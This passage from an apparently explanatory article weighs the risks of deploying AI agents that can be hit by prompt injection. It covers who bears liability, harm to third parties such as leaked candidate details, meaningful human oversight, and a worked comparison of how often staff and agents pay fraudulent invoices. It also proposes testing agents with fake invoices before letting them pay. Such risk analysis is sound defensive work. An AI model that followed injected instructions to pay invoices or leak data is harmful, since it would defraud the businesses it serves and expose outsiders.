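These documents assign duties, but contracts and national law determine who pays when an injection succeeds. Anthropic makes customers responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf. Constantin reports that Deliverance AI similarly says banks stay accountable when their agents fail. Vendors have an obvious interest in this view, but they may not be able to leave all the regulatory responsibility to the bank. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK finance, has warned that firms may need its permission to build agents.

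A company should include the full loss in its estimate unless a contract clearly requires someone else to pay. It should also count harm to outsiders. If the recruitment assistant leaks the details of 500 candidates, the employer may lose little money, but the candidates face a risk of fraud and had no say in the decision. An estimate that includes only the employer's costs would understate the assistant's risk.

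Amer and colleagues argue that a person who oversees a system needs enough information, time and authority to question it, change it or suspend it. A company doesn't meet this condition if it assigns an employee to approve 500 payments a day and then blames that employee when a payment turns out to be fraudulent.

### The case for deploying anyway

Some residual risk is normal in security. Companies use email although phishing still works, and they accept card payments although some are fraudulent. OpenAI similarly compares prompt injection to online scams. A company that rejected every system with a non-zero attack success rate would have to give up most of the systems it already uses.

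Having people process the invoices also carries risk, because an attacker can deceive them instead. If staff paid 1% of the fraudulent invoices in the example, they would pay about 180 a year, compared with 37 for an agent with a 0.2% attack success rate and 910 for one with a 5% rate. So the agent could be much safer than the staff or much more dangerous. Staff mistakes are also less likely to happen all at once, so a company might reasonably prefer the staff even if they paid slightly more fraudulent invoices on average.

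The history of SQL injection, as David C tells it, is a reason not to rush deployment. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults became common only after a decade of breaches and data leaks, and he worries that prompt injection will cause a similar wave of breaches. Fogel thinks most organisations are already "deploying agents faster than they can govern them".

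That is a good argument against giving agents broad permissions now, but a weaker one against the summariser or an agent with a low spending limit. Before a company lets the agent pay anything, it could spend a few months having the agent propose payments while staff make them, with testers sending both the same fake invoices. The company would then know how often each is fooled, instead of assuming a rate of 0.2%, 1% or 5%.
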